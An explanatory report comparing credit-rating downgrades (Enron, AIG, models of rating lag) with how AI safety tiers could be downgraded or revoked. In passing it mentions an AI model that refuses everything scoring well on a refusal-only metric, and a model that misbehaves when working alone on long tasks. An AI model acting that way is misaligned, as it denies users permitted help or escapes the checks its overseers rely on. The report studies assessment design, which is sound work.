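# Lessons from credit rating downgrades for revoking an AI system's safety tier

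## What credit ratings and AI safety tiers are, and what a downgrade does

A credit rating is a letter grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or a security is to default, or fail to pay what it owes. Private agencies have published these grades for more than a century, and three of them (S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch) dominate the business. AI safety tiers are much newer. A tier is a level on a published scale that an assessor assigns to an AI system, and it determines which permissions or duties apply. For example, it might determine whether a company may release a model, or which protections the model needs first. In both cases, an assessor grades something risky, other people act on the grade, and the assessor may later have to lower it.

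The most visible failures of credit ratings have involved downgrades. Agencies have often downgraded borrowers late, after investors had lost confidence in them. Downgrades tend to cluster, so many ratings fall together just when markets are least able to cope. Some ratings also start too high, a problem known as rating inflation, which critics blame mainly on borrowers paying for their own ratings.

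### How an agency makes a rating and keeps it current

The S&P Global Ratings (2025) scale runs from AAA down to D, for default. Grades from AA to CCC can carry a plus or minus sign, and one step, such as from A to A-minus, is called a notch. Moody's uses different symbols for equivalent grades, so its Aa2 corresponds to S&P's AA. The most important boundary separates investment grade, which is BBB-minus (Baa3 at Moody's) and above, from speculative grade, which is everything below. Many rules and contracts treat the two very differently.

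S&P insists that its grades rank borrowers and are not probabilities of default, but readers can estimate rough probabilities from the historical record. The right-hand column below comes from S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), which covers corporate borrowers from 1981 to 2024.

| Grade | S&P's description of the borrower, in brief | Average share defaulting within a year |
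| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | Extremely strong capacity to pay | 0.00% |
| AA | Very strong capacity | 0.02% |
| A | Strong, but somewhat exposed to bad conditions | 0.05% |
| BBB | Adequate; bad conditions could weaken it | 0.14% |
| BB | Less vulnerable in the near term, with major uncertainties | 0.56% |
| B | More vulnerable, but able to pay for now | 2.93% |
| CCC to C | Vulnerable now, and dependent on good conditions | 26.12% |

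A rating usually begins with a request from the borrower. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024), analysts make a first evaluation, meet the management, do their analysis and take a recommendation to a committee, which votes. The agency then tells the borrower and publishes the grade. Analysts may see information that the public does not, but they don't audit it, and S&P disclaims any duty to verify it. A rating can therefore be no more reliable than the borrower's accounts. For strong borrowers, analysts also try to look past the ups and downs of the business cycle. The resulting "through-the-cycle" ratings are, by design, steadier and slower to change than market prices.

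After an agency publishes a rating, it monitors the rating to keep it current, a process called surveillance. Staff of the SEC (2025), the US securities regulator, found that some agencies send every rating back to a committee at fixed intervals, while others do a lighter check to see which ratings need a committee. They also found that one small agency had missed its own annual deadline for reviews and had maintained a rating despite going three quarters without receiving the financial information it needed.

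A rating agency has two public ways to warn that a grade may change. An outlook shows which direction the rating may move, and at S&P it covers up to two years for investment-grade borrowers and up to one year for speculative-grade ones. A watch listing, which S&P calls CreditWatch, is more urgent. S&P uses it when something specific has happened, such as a merger or a regulator's action, and its analysts need more information to settle the grade, normally within 90 days. Neither warning commits the agency to a change, and S&P can cut a rating without warning if its analysts can judge a sudden change at once.

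Ireland's downgrade during the euro crisis followed the usual sequence. Moody's (2010) opened a review on 5 October and closed it 73 days later by cutting the government's bonds five notches, from Aa2 to Baa1, only two notches above the lowest investment grade. It left the outlook negative, a warning that further cuts could follow.

The borrower normally pays for a credit rating. Under this issuer-pays model, the agency charges the borrower a fee and publishes the grade for free. Under the investor-pays model, the people who use ratings buy them. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* classes S&P, Moody's and Fitch as issuer-pay and puts their combined share of the UK market at nearly 92 percent. SEC staff say the issuer-pays model creates a conflict of interest because an agency may grade generously to keep a client. They also see conflicts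 in the investor-pays model, since an investor about to buy a bond would earn a higher yield if its grade were lower.

Agencies try to contain the problem by keeping sales staff out of rating committees, but this doesn't always work. Sidley's *US SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report on NRSROs* (2024) is a law firm's summary of an earlier round of examinations of NRSROs, the rating agencies registered with the SEC. It describes a person at a large agency who chaired rating committees and pressed colleagues for higher grades for business reasons.

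Many people rely on credit ratings. Fund managers' contracts often name the agencies whose ratings count, some bond indices include only securities that particular agencies have rated, and insurers use ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold. Governments helped create this reliance. In 1936 the US bank regulator barred banks from holding bonds below investment grade (Carrier Management, 2013), and in 1975 the SEC began using ratings in its capital rule for brokers (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Congress told federal agencies in 2010 to remove ratings from their rules, but that did not change private contracts.

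A downgrade can badly hurt a borrower even though it doesn't itself change the borrower's cash or debts. Lenders ask for more interest, and a fund allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds may have to sell. Some contracts also contain a rating trigger, a clause that takes effect when the rating falls to a stated level and may require the borrower to hand over cash or repay early. When many such rules apply at the same point on the scale, they create a cliff effect, where a one-notch drop from BBB-minus to BB-plus reflects a small change of opinion but has large, sudden consequences.

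### What people call a tier in AI

AI has no common scale, and the labels that people call tiers measure different things. Some even run in opposite directions.

AI developers grade their own models. Anthropic, for example, introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023. A model's level depends on how dangerous the company thinks it could be, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. On developers' scales like this one, a higher number usually means more danger.

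A higher safety grade from an outside body normally means a safer system. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one such grade, a Safety Index for AI models. The company, which runs benchmarks, sends each model harmful requests and harmless ones on similar topics. The score combines how often the model refuses the harmful requests with how often it answers the harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first. This narrow measure leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy for now, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still misbehave when it works alone on a long task.

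Grades like these also need a rule for developers that withhold information. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood who posts under that name, asks whether an assessor should mark a developer down for refusing access or make its best guess. Guessing rewards companies that hide bad results, but marking them down can damage the ratings' credibility. After the project AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind said they found the ratings less credible. Anyone reading a low grade would want to know whether the assessor found danger or lacked evidence.

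A certificate from a licensed verifier is usually all or nothing. The closest legal equivalent is in the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council (2026) amended in June 2026. Under the Act, a "notified body", an organisation approved by a member state to assess products, can certify certain high-risk AI systems for up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the fault by the body's deadline. The provider is entitled to reasons and can appeal.

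Some AI certificates cover how a company manages AI and don't grade any particular model. BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026) announces one such certificate, under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

An assurance level grades the audit, so an auditor could work at the highest level and still conclude that the system is dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four such levels.

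Tier numbering is inconsistent, so this report uses "downgrade" to mean moving an AI system to a tier that signals less safety or more risk, whether its number is higher or lower. Revocation means removing the tier altogether.

| Label | A higher level means | Downgrade | Revocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's capability or safeguard level | More danger | Moving the model up the scale | Dropping the level and putting nothing in its place |
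| Outside body's safety grade | Safer | Lowering the grade | Removing the grade |
| Licensed verifier's certificate | Usually no levels | Restricting what the certificate covers | Withdrawing the certificate |
| Assurance level | A more thorough audit | None; a lower level means weaker evidence | None; the audit's finding may lapse, and any tier that rests on it then needs review |

Credit agencies can also remove ratings for reasons other than the borrower's credit quality. Under Moody's policy *Withdrawal of Credit Ratings*, the agency withdraws a rating when it stops rating the borrower or the debt, for any of several reasons. Where feasible, it first updates the grade to reflect its current opinion. Without this update, the final grade of a borrower in trouble could be out of date.

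Taking away an assessor's licence is different from a downgrade. More than a decade ago, the SEC barred the small agency Egan-Jones from rating government debt and asset-backed securities. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports that the regulator still had doubts when the firm asked to return. Egan-Jones remains registered to rate banks, insurers and companies.

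As of early December 2026, no outside body is publicly known to have revoked an AI system's safety tier. A revocation could have gone unreported, since a company has little reason to publicize losing a certificate. Regulators have blocked AI products, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT in 2023, but ChatGPT had no tier to revoke.

### Where the comparison may fail

Credit ratings are checked against defaults, which happen on a known date and are common enough to show whether borrowers with low ratings fail more often. S&P counted 145 corporate defaults worldwide in 2024, and S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up* reports that the number fell 19 percent in 2025.

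S&P measures how well its grades rank borrowers by default risk with the Gini ratio, which compares how concentrated defaults are among the lowest-graded borrowers with what a perfect ranking would show. A ratio of 100 percent means that all the defaulters were ranked at the bottom, and zero means that the grades did no better than chance. S&P's corporate grades have averaged 82.9 percent for defaults within one year and 69.2 percent for defaults within seven years.

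AI assessors have nothing like this for the failures that matter most. Suppose that the 56 models in Artificial Analysis's index each run for a year without a catastrophe. If each has the same yearly chance *p* of causing one, the probability that none does is (1 − *p*)^56, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 5.2 percent. So a clean year could not rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, a failure rate well above the 2.93 percent of a B-rated borrower. This calculation treats the models as independent, but a single new attack might work on many of them, which would make a clean year even weaker evidence. Smaller failures, such as a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, are common enough to score assessors on, but it is unknown whether skill at predicting them carries over to catastrophes.

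The top of the credit scale has a milder version of the same problem. No AAA company in S&P's data has defaulted within a year of holding that grade, and 19 of the 44 years had no investment-grade defaults. S&P counted 24 corporate defaults in 2007, none of them investment grade, and 268 in 2009. A period with few defaults therefore provides very little evidence about the best grades, which are the ones a high safety tier would most resemble.

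An AI system's safety can also change much faster than a borrower's credit quality. A borrower's quality mostly drifts as debts build up or a competitor takes customers, and in 2024 S&P lowered its rating on only 5.8 percent of corporate borrowers. A model can become less safe without changing at all, because somebody publishes a new attack, a customer connects it to email and a payment account, or people start using it for jobs that the tests never covered. A recession can likewise bankrupt a company that has changed nothing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. By comparison, a watch listing at S&P can take 90 days, and an EU certificate can run for years.

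Lowering an AI model's safety tier does not in itself make the model more dangerous, whereas a credit downgrade raises a borrower's interest bill and so can push it closer to default.

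## Enron, 2001: why ratings fall late

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. It was the seventh-largest corporation in the United States by one ranking. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all rated its debt investment grade until 28 November, four days before the filing, when all three cut it deep into speculative grade. Each agency had already lowered its rating during the previous month, but only by one or two notches at a time.

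Most of the dates below come from the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Rating the Raters* (2002), the record of a hearing at which the agencies' analysts explained their Enron ratings.

| Date in 2001 | Event at Enron | Moody's | S&P | Fitch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early October | | Baa1 | BBB-plus | BBB-plus |
| 16 October | Reports a quarterly loss of $618 million | Opens a review | | |
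| 25 October | Draws its $3 billion bank credit line | | Negative outlook | Negative watch |
| 29 October | | Baa2 | | |
| 1 November | | | BBB | |
| 5 November | | | | BBB-minus |
| 9 November | Announces a merger with its rival Dynegy | Baa3 | BBB-minus | |
| 28 November | Merger collapses | B2 | B-minus | CC |
| 2 December | Files for bankruptcy | | | |

Enron's shareholders lost confidence faster than the rating agencies did. The share price fell 59 percent in 17 days, from $20.65 at the close on 22 October to $8.41 on 8 November, the day Enron admitted that it had overstated its earnings by more than half a billion dollars since 1997. No agency cut Enron's rating by more than two notches in that time. Shareholders lose their money before lenders do, so a falling share price does not necessarily predict default, but a fall that steep made it hard to believe that lending to Enron was still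 safe.

S&P's analysts also reassured people in public. On 2 November Ronald Barone, who managed S&P's work on Enron, said on a conference call that he was confident there were "no more surprises to come". He later told the senators that his confidence had come from Enron's new managers, who had not yet finished their own investigation.

### The agencies' defence

The agencies' main defence was that Enron had misled them. *Testimony of John Diaz* (Diaz, 2002), given for Moody's, called Enron's public disclosures and its answers to the agency's questions "misleading and incomplete". In late 1999 Enron began pressing for a higher rating and gave Moody's what its executives called a "kitchen sink" disclosure of everything it owned and owed. The disclosure left out several partnerships, and in March 2000 Moody's raised the rating by one notch. In August 2001, after Enron's chief executive resigned,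 Moody's asked whether any write-downs were coming. Enron's managers said no, and two months later they announced about $1 billion of charges. Barone of S&P likewise said Enron had passed off almost $4 billion of loans as financial hedges.

The senators were not persuaded, because rating agencies could see confidential information that other analysts could not and had still been no quicker than the newspapers. Senator Jim Bunning recalled that an independent analyst, Howard Schilit, had read Enron's public filings the night before an earlier hearing and found multiple problems. But Schilit read them after the collapse and knew what he was looking for, so this is weaker evidence against the agencies than it seems. Bunning also gave the stronger example of a *Fortune* journalist who had asked analysts in March 2001 how Enron made its money. The one from S&P replied, "If you figure it out, let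 me know." An analyst who can't explain where a company's profits come from already has a reason to doubt its rating, whether or not the company is lying.

The defence is also much stronger for the years before 16 October than for the six weeks after it. In those six weeks the agencies knew that Enron's accounts were unreliable. Moody's decided on 7 November to cut Enron below investment grade but did so only three weeks later.

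According to *Enron's Credit Rating* (2003), a staff investigation by the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, Moody's analysts believed that Enron could stay investment grade only by merging with the financially stronger Dynegy. They doubted that the merger would go through, because the draft terms let Dynegy withdraw in several circumstances, including if Enron's rating fell below investment grade. On the evening of 7 November, a rating committee decided to cut Enron's rating to below investment grade. Diaz described the cut as three notches, from Baa2 to Ba2. An analyst phoned Enron with the news at about eight the next morning.

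Enron's finance chief replied that up to $1 billion of new equity might be coming, and Moody's held back its press release. Executives from JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and ChevronTexaco, which owned about a quarter of Dynegy, then called Moody's. Debra Perry, a senior managing director at Moody's, told the investigators that bankers that senior had never contacted her about any other company's rating. She and her colleagues spent about three hours with the banks that afternoon. According to Diaz, Moody's learned that the banks would put in $500 million and that the parties would remove the rating triggers from the merger agreement. On 9 November, Moody's cut Enron's rating by one notch instead of three.

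The Senate staff found no improper pressure and concluded that Moody's had responded to new information. That seems fair, since the extra money did make the merger more likely and a downgrade would have ended it. Enron's former president told the staff that its business model could not work below investment grade, because trading partners would leave and rating triggers would force it to find cash. On 9 November, Moody's also cut Enron's short-term rating to the lowest level on that scale, which was a sharper warning than its long-term grade suggests.

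Moody's long-term rating of Enron now depended on a deal closing, and Enron kept using up cash while Moody's waited. Diaz said his analysts had concluded by Thanksgiving, 22 November, that the rating belonged below investment grade. Enron then promised still more equity, and Moody's waited for the terms, which offered far less than promised. Moody's committee voted unanimously on 27 November for a five-notch cut.

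### How slow ratings are by design

Enron hid its debts and then seemed about to be rescued, so its case is a poor guide to how quickly agencies react to an ordinary decline. Ratings also lag for companies that hide nothing, and part of that lag is deliberate.

Agencies that rate through the cycle look past a borrower's bad years. They are also slow to change the rating when the lasting part of the borrower's default risk has changed, a practice called a "prudent migration policy" ("migration" is the industry's term for a rating change).

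Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness*, measured both habits. They took S&P's quarter-end ratings of 1,629 companies between 1981 and 2001 and matched them to accounts and share prices. They then built scoring models from six facts about each company:

- its working capital, retained earnings and operating profit, each relative to its assets
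- the market value of its shares relative to its debts
- its size
- the number of years since it first received a rating

One model uses these facts to predict S&P's grade, and others use them to predict default within one year or six years. Every quarter, Altman and Rijken ranked the companies by score and gave each grade to as many companies as S&P had. This produced ratings on S&P's scale that changed whenever a company's figures changed enough.

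The model ratings changed far more often than the real ones. In an average quarter, S&P changed 5.6 percent of its ratings, while the model that imitates S&P's long-term view changed 27 percent and the model of default within one year changed about 40 percent. Since the long-term model still changed its ratings about five times as often as S&P did, taking a long-term view cannot fully explain why S&P's ratings changed so rarely.

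Altman and Rijken therefore added a rule with two settings. The first is how far the model's grade must differ from the current rating before the rating changes. The second is how much of that difference the change covers. They tried different values until the model's ratings changed as rarely as S&P's and showed the same tendency to keep moving in one direction. In the best match, the threshold was 1.8 notches, a downgrade covered 70 percent of the difference, and an upgrade covered 60 percent.

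Suppose a borrower's credit quality falls by half a notch every quarter. Under this rule, its rating would change as follows, in notches before rounding.

| Quarter | Total fall in quality | Gap before any change | Downgrade | Gap left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | None | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | None | 1.1 |
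| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 | None | 1.6 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.47 | 0.63 |

The agency does nothing for three quarters, although the borrower is getting steadily worse. In the fourth quarter the gap passes 1.8, so the rating falls by 70 percent of 2.0, which is 1.4 notches, and 0.6 remains. That remainder gives the next downgrade a head start, and it comes after three more quarters instead of four. If the decline continues, the rating will stay about 1.1 notches too high on average, which is a little over two quarters behind. (Published ratings move in whole notches. If the agency rounds the running total, readers would see a one-notch cut in the fourth quarter and a two-notch cut in the seventh.)

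A borrower whose quality dropped by 1.5 notches and then recovered would keep its rating throughout, which is the purpose of the threshold. But one downgrade makes another more likely, because the agency has closed only part of the gap between the rating and the borrower's quality. In the two years after a downgrade, S&P's actual ratings fell by roughly another 0.3 notches on average, beyond the normal trend.

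No agency has published a rule like this one. The 1.8, 70 and 60 are the settings at which a simple rule best reproduces S&P's behaviour, and they depend on the scoring model. But Moody's came close to describing the second half of the rule in January 2002, when it spoke of cutting ratings several notches at once "rather than slowly reducing the rating over a period of time".

Altman and Rijken found that S&P's downgrades came 0.56 years later than the matching moves in the one-year default model, and its upgrades 0.79 years later. For downgrades, they attributed 0.32 years of delay to the long-term focus and 0.42 years to the threshold and partial adjustment. S&P's analysts shortened the delay by 0.18 years, perhaps because they watch weak companies more closely or have private information.

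The delay also makes ratings worse at predicting defaults in the near future. Altman and Rijken measured this with an accuracy ratio, which works like S&P's Gini ratio. For defaults within a year, the two habits together lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points, and the analysts' better information added back only two. For defaults within six years, S&P's ratings scored about one point higher than the model. Smoothing therefore hurts a lender with money at risk for a year much more than a fund that holds bonds for six years, which loses very little.

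Their results are less consistent on how much stability the two habits add. In the working paper, rating changes become 7.4 times rarer, and the migration policy accounts for most of the reduction, as it did in their earlier *How rating agencies achieve rating stability* (2004). But Altman and Rijken's *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics* (2005) puts the factor at 3.5 and attributes the reduction equally to the two habits. The threshold and the two percentages are the same in both 2005 papers.

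They also left out watch listings and outlooks, so they overstate the delay for anyone who follows those warnings. Kiff reports in *Sovereign credit ratings* that S&P put governments on negative watch 111 times between 1989 and March 2012, and that 74 of those listings led to a downgrade, after 48 days on average. Moody's likewise put Enron under review on the day Enron reported its loss.

### How avoiding reversals makes ratings late

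Moody's has given a simpler reason for its caution, saying that it changes a rating only when it thinks a reversal soon afterwards is unlikely. Löffler (2002) asked in *Avoiding the rating bounce* how much of the agencies' behaviour this policy alone could explain.

In Löffler's model, a borrower's credit quality is a number that takes a random step every month. The model has no business cycle, so the agency has no temporary changes to ignore. The rating scale has 17 grades of equal width. An agency that changes the rating as soon as quality crosses a boundary will often have to change it back. Most crossings are small, so a borrower that has just fallen into a lower grade is usually close to the boundary and has almost an even chance of being back above it later. In the simulations, this agency reversed itself more than twice as often as it made two changes in the same direction.

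To avoid that, the agency can wait until quality is some distance *d* past the boundary. Löffler scales credit quality so that its changes over a year have a standard deviation of 1. The probability that quality is back across the boundary *m* years later is then Φ(−*d*/√*m*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this probability at or below *p* requires

*d* ≥ √*m* × Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*).

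If the agency accepts a 20 percent chance of reversal over one year, *d* must be at least 0.84. A grade is 0.91 wide, so the borrower has to fall through almost all of the next grade down before the agency moves it there.

Löffler simulated 10,000 ten-year histories for each version of the rule. The borrower starts at a grade equivalent to BB, with a 0.94 percent chance of defaulting within a year. The last column shows how high that chance has typically risen a month before the first downgrade.

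| Agency's policy | Ratings unchanged after one year | Same-direction changes for each reversal | Chance of default just before first downgrade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the rating at every crossing | 35% | 0.39 | 1.04% |
| Do the same, but check only every six months | Not given | 0.80 | 1.16% |
| Accept a 20% chance of reversal over six months | 55% | 1.71 | 1.30% |
| Accept a 10% chance of reversal over one year | 87% | 4.01 | 2.41% |

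Avoiding reversals therefore makes rating changes rare and late. It also makes them serially dependent, meaning that one downgrade tends to be followed by another. A borrower gets its first downgrade only when it is already deep inside the lower grade and close to the next boundary.

An agency that checks a borrower twice a year, and grades it correctly each time, has more up-to-date ratings than one that checks every month but changes a rating only when the chance of reversing the change within six months is 20 percent or less. If the monthly agency instead accepts a 30 percent chance of reversal within three months, its ratings are about as up to date as those of the agency that checks twice a year.

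Löffler's model also helps to separate caution from neglect. Earlier research on real bonds found an average of about 1.75 same-direction rating changes for each reversal. Infrequent checking doesn't produce runs like that, since the simulated figure was only 0.89 even with one review a year. Löffler adds that analysts may also be slow to absorb bad news, and that his simulations can't rule this out. The policy doesn't have to explain everything either, because the long-term focus that he left out of the model would make ratings steadier still. He suggested that agencies publish how far past a boundary a borrower must go before they change its rating, so that investors would at least know what a grade meant.

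### Why Moody's kept its ratings slow

After Enron, Moody's considered giving up some of this caution. In January 2002 it proposed larger and more immediate downgrades, and reviews that would last weeks instead of months. By February it had dropped most of the plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Moody's Drops Proposal to Assess Credit More Often* quotes Chris Mahoney, who chaired Moody's credit policy committee, on the investors Moody's had consulted: "They were very, very vocally opposed to an increase in ratings volatility."

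Moody's kept the shorter reviews. Its review before downgrading Ford in January 2002 took three days, while its previous review of the company had taken two months. It also said it would look more closely at bond and share prices, without letting them replace its own analysis.

Investors ask for slower ratings because a rating change costs them money. Those who must sell a bond when it loses its investment grade have to do so while other holders are selling too. Even those who could keep it may make expensive trades to bring their portfolios back into line. Investors who want a faster signal can already look at market prices, and the investors Moody's consulted did not want ratings that simply followed those prices. Regulators worried that prompt downgrades in a crisis would deepen it by making banks and funds sell in a hurry.

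The agencies have their own reasons to change ratings slowly. A quick reversal makes an agency look foolish, even if the borrower's condition did change twice. A mistaken downgrade can also damage the borrower enough to make the lower rating accurate, and Moody's has said that it takes particular care to avoid this. Diaz testified that Enron's fees were less than a quarter of one percent of Moody's revenue in 2001, which counts against some critics' suspicion that agencies go easy on borrowers because borrowers pay them. Altman and Rijken's estimates don't suggest special leniency either, since S&P lagged less on downgrades than on upgrades.

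It is unclear whether most investors agreed with the ones Moody's heard from. Altman and Rijken cite a survey from the same year in which investors complained that ratings were too slow. In a 1998 survey, 70 percent of investors wanted ratings to reflect recent changes in default risk even if those changes would probably reverse within a year. The responses may differ because different kinds of investors were asked. Diaz said Moody's had met more than twenty asset management firms, and firms like these are the most exposed to forced sales and trading costs. The firms Moody's met also said that a borrower should get a chance to fix a correctable problem before a downgrade, which is roughly what Enron got in November 2001.

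### Whether slow ratings fall further in the end

An agency that puts off small downgrades may have to make a large one later. Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher (2013), in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, tested this by comparing through-the-cycle ratings with "point-in-time" ratings, which follow the current value of the borrower's assets. The through-the-cycle ratings were steadier at first, but because they changed late, they were more prone to sudden large drops and worse at predicting defaults. Kiff and his co-authors also tried a version in which the borrower had to pass a harsher stress test to earn its grade. This went about halfway towards preventing the sudden drops, though an agency could still choose to delay.

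Kiff, who worked at the International Monetary Fund, wrote that smoothing rules can "bottle up" downgrades, and he gave examples from government ratings. Between the start of 2007 and June 2010, six countries with investment-grade ratings lost three or more notches within twelve months. Moody's cut Iceland seven notches, from Aaa to Baa1, between May and December 2008.

These cases are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Kiff's list adds up all the downgrades within a year, so it doesn't show how many came in one step. Iceland's finances collapsed in 2008, so even a rating with no smoothing would have fallen a long way.

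Two of the three economists, Kiff and Kisser, have since revised part of the 2013 finding. Their paper *Rating Through-the-Cycle* (2018, last updated January 2024) used a large set of through-the-cycle ratings that banks had made for internal use. It found no evidence that steadier ratings were less accurate, and the result held across periods and types of asset. A bank can lower a private grade without setting off sales across the market, so it may have less reason to wait than an agency that publishes its ratings. The loss of accuracy that Altman and Rijken measured in S&P's ratings could therefore be real without being an unavoidable result of looking at the long term. The newer result concerns accuracy and doesn't show whether smoothed ratings fall in bigger steps.

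AI safety tiers would fall late for the same reasons if changing a tier were expensive for the companies that rely on it, restoring a lowered tier embarrassed the assessor, and the assessor had some reason to hope that a bad result was temporary. A developer's promise to fix a weakness within weeks could provide that reason, much as the Dynegy merger did for Moody's. The assessor would be less inclined to delay if it could repeat its tests within a day and customers could cope with a tier that dropped and then recovered.

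## AIG, 2008: how one downgrade can cause a collapse

A downgrade threatened Enron partly because of the rating triggers in its contracts. In December 2001, the month Enron filed for bankruptcy, Moody's asked nearly 1,900 US companies outside the financial sector to list all their rating triggers. In 2008, such triggers helped push AIG, a global insurer with $1 trillion in assets, to the edge of bankruptcy within a day of a downgrade.

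### What triggers do

Moody's (2002) concentrated on the 771 companies that replied and were rated Ba1 (one notch below investment grade) or higher. Of these, 87.5 percent had at least one trigger, and they reported 2,819 triggers with 3,681 effects, because one clause can have several effects as a rating falls. Under a swap agreement, for example, a company might have to pay more at one rating level and post collateral (cash or other assets that the other side holds against a possible loss) at the next, and the contract might end at a third.

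These totals are rough. One retailer reported 404 triggers, nearly all of which would only have required it to buy outside insurance for its buildings. But some companies wrote "multiple occurrences" instead of a number, so Moody's thought its count was too low.

The table shows some of the main effects. Its last column gives the share that companies had disclosed in their filings with the SEC.

| Effect | What happens to the company | Share of all effects | Share disclosed |
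| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pricing grid | It pays more interest | 21.1% | 42.4% |
| Collateral or guarantee | It must hand over cash, other assets or a bank's guarantee | 21.6% | 6.2% |
| Termination | The other side can end a swap and collect what the company owes on it | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| Default | It loses a credit line or other funding, and lenders may demand repayment | 5.3% | 20.1% |
| Acceleration | It must repay a bank early | 4.0% | 19.6% |
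| Put | Bondholders can make it buy back their bonds | 3.0% | 45.5% |

A pricing grid is mild because it raises the company's borrowing costs but lets it keep its loan. Acceleration, default and put clauses are far more dangerous because they take cash from a company that has just become less able to borrow. Moody's called the worst of them potentially "life-threatening".

Companies had disclosed only 22.5 percent of their triggers to investors, and just over half of the disclosed triggers were pricing grids. Some finance departments found triggers they hadn't known about when they searched their files on Moody's behalf.

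One trigger can also set off another, or lead to a further downgrade. If Northern Border Partners had lost its investment-grade rating, it would have had to offer to buy back $475 million of notes, and making that offer would have put it in default on its bank loan. If Motorola's rating fell below Baa2 or BBB, its banks could claim its US inventories and unpaid customer bills as security. That would have left less for its other lenders and given a reason to downgrade their debt again.

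*Market Dynamics Associated with Credit Ratings* (Gonzalez, Haas and colleagues, 2004) explains that lenders sign such contracts for the protection, and borrowers sign them for the lower interest rate they get in return. But the protection works best when only one lender has it. If many lenders can demand cash at the same rating, their demands may bankrupt the borrower, leaving none of them protected.

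Rating triggers this dangerous were rare. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2002 S&P survey of more than 1,000 investment-grade borrowers in the US and Europe. About half had some obligation linked to their ratings, but fewer than 3 percent were seriously vulnerable to a sudden demand for cash.

### AIG's cliff

AIG's financial products unit sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the bond defaults. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that the unit had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt by the end of 2007. Most of its trouble came from $78 billion of swaps on collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which pool mortgages and other debts and divide the payments into slices. AIG mostly insured the most senior slices, which take losses only after the junior ones.

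If the insured securities lost market value, AIG often had to give the buyer collateral, even though nothing had defaulted. Many contracts required no collateral for small losses while AIG's rating stayed high. Goldman Sachs, for example, had bought swaps on $17.1 billion of securities. As long as AIG's unit kept a rating in the AA range, AIG owed Goldman no collateral until the securities' value had changed by 4 percent. If they had lost 3 percent, AIG would have owed nothing, but a downgrade that removed the allowance would have made it owe about $510 million at once, even if the securities had lost no more value. McDonald and Paulson point out that a loss AIG hasn't yet covered is equivalent to a loan from the swap's buyer, and a downgrade made that loan due immediately.

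AIG told investors about this in advance. ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) quotes the estimates in AIG's August filing, when Moody's rated the company Aa3 and S&P rated it AA-minus.

| Downgrade by both agencies | Extra collateral | Extra payments if contracts ended early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One notch, to A1 and A-plus | Up to $13.3 billion | Up to $4.6 billion |
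| A second notch, to A2 and A | A further $1.2 billion | Up to a further $0.8 billion |

A one-notch downgrade could therefore cost AIG up to $17.9 billion, and a second notch only about $2 billion more. AIG thought some of the contracts were unlikely to be terminated early, because the counterparties would lose something valuable. Even so, this was a cliff effect, and it came six notches above the bottom of investment grade, where the cliff usually is.

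In August 2008, S&P saw a "meaningful chance of a one-notch downgrade" for AIG, according to Insurance Journal's *S&P Sees No Affect on AIG’s Ratings from Q2 Loss* (2008). AIG itself estimated that even this small downgrade would cause nearly all the damage that a larger one would.

### The downgrade and the rescue

AIG was already short of cash by the second week of September, when it had about $9 billion, according to *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report. Most of the assets it could have sold quickly belonged to its insurance companies, whose regulators restricted transfers to the parent. Money market funds had also stopped buying much of its short-term debt. On Friday 12 September, S&P and Moody's warned that they might downgrade AIG, and its executives told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its survival was in doubt.

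The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September. The Fed tried to get a group of banks to lend to AIG, but after Lehman's failure the banks wanted to protect their own balance sheets. That afternoon S&P cut AIG's rating by three notches, to A-minus, while Moody's and Fitch cut theirs by two each. Even S&P's new grade was three notches above the lowest investment grade.

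McDonald and Paulson show how much collateral the buyers of AIG's CDO swaps were demanding, in billions of dollars.

| Date in 2008 | Demanded in total | Paid by AIG | Still owed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 June | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| 12 September | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 September | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| 16 September | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

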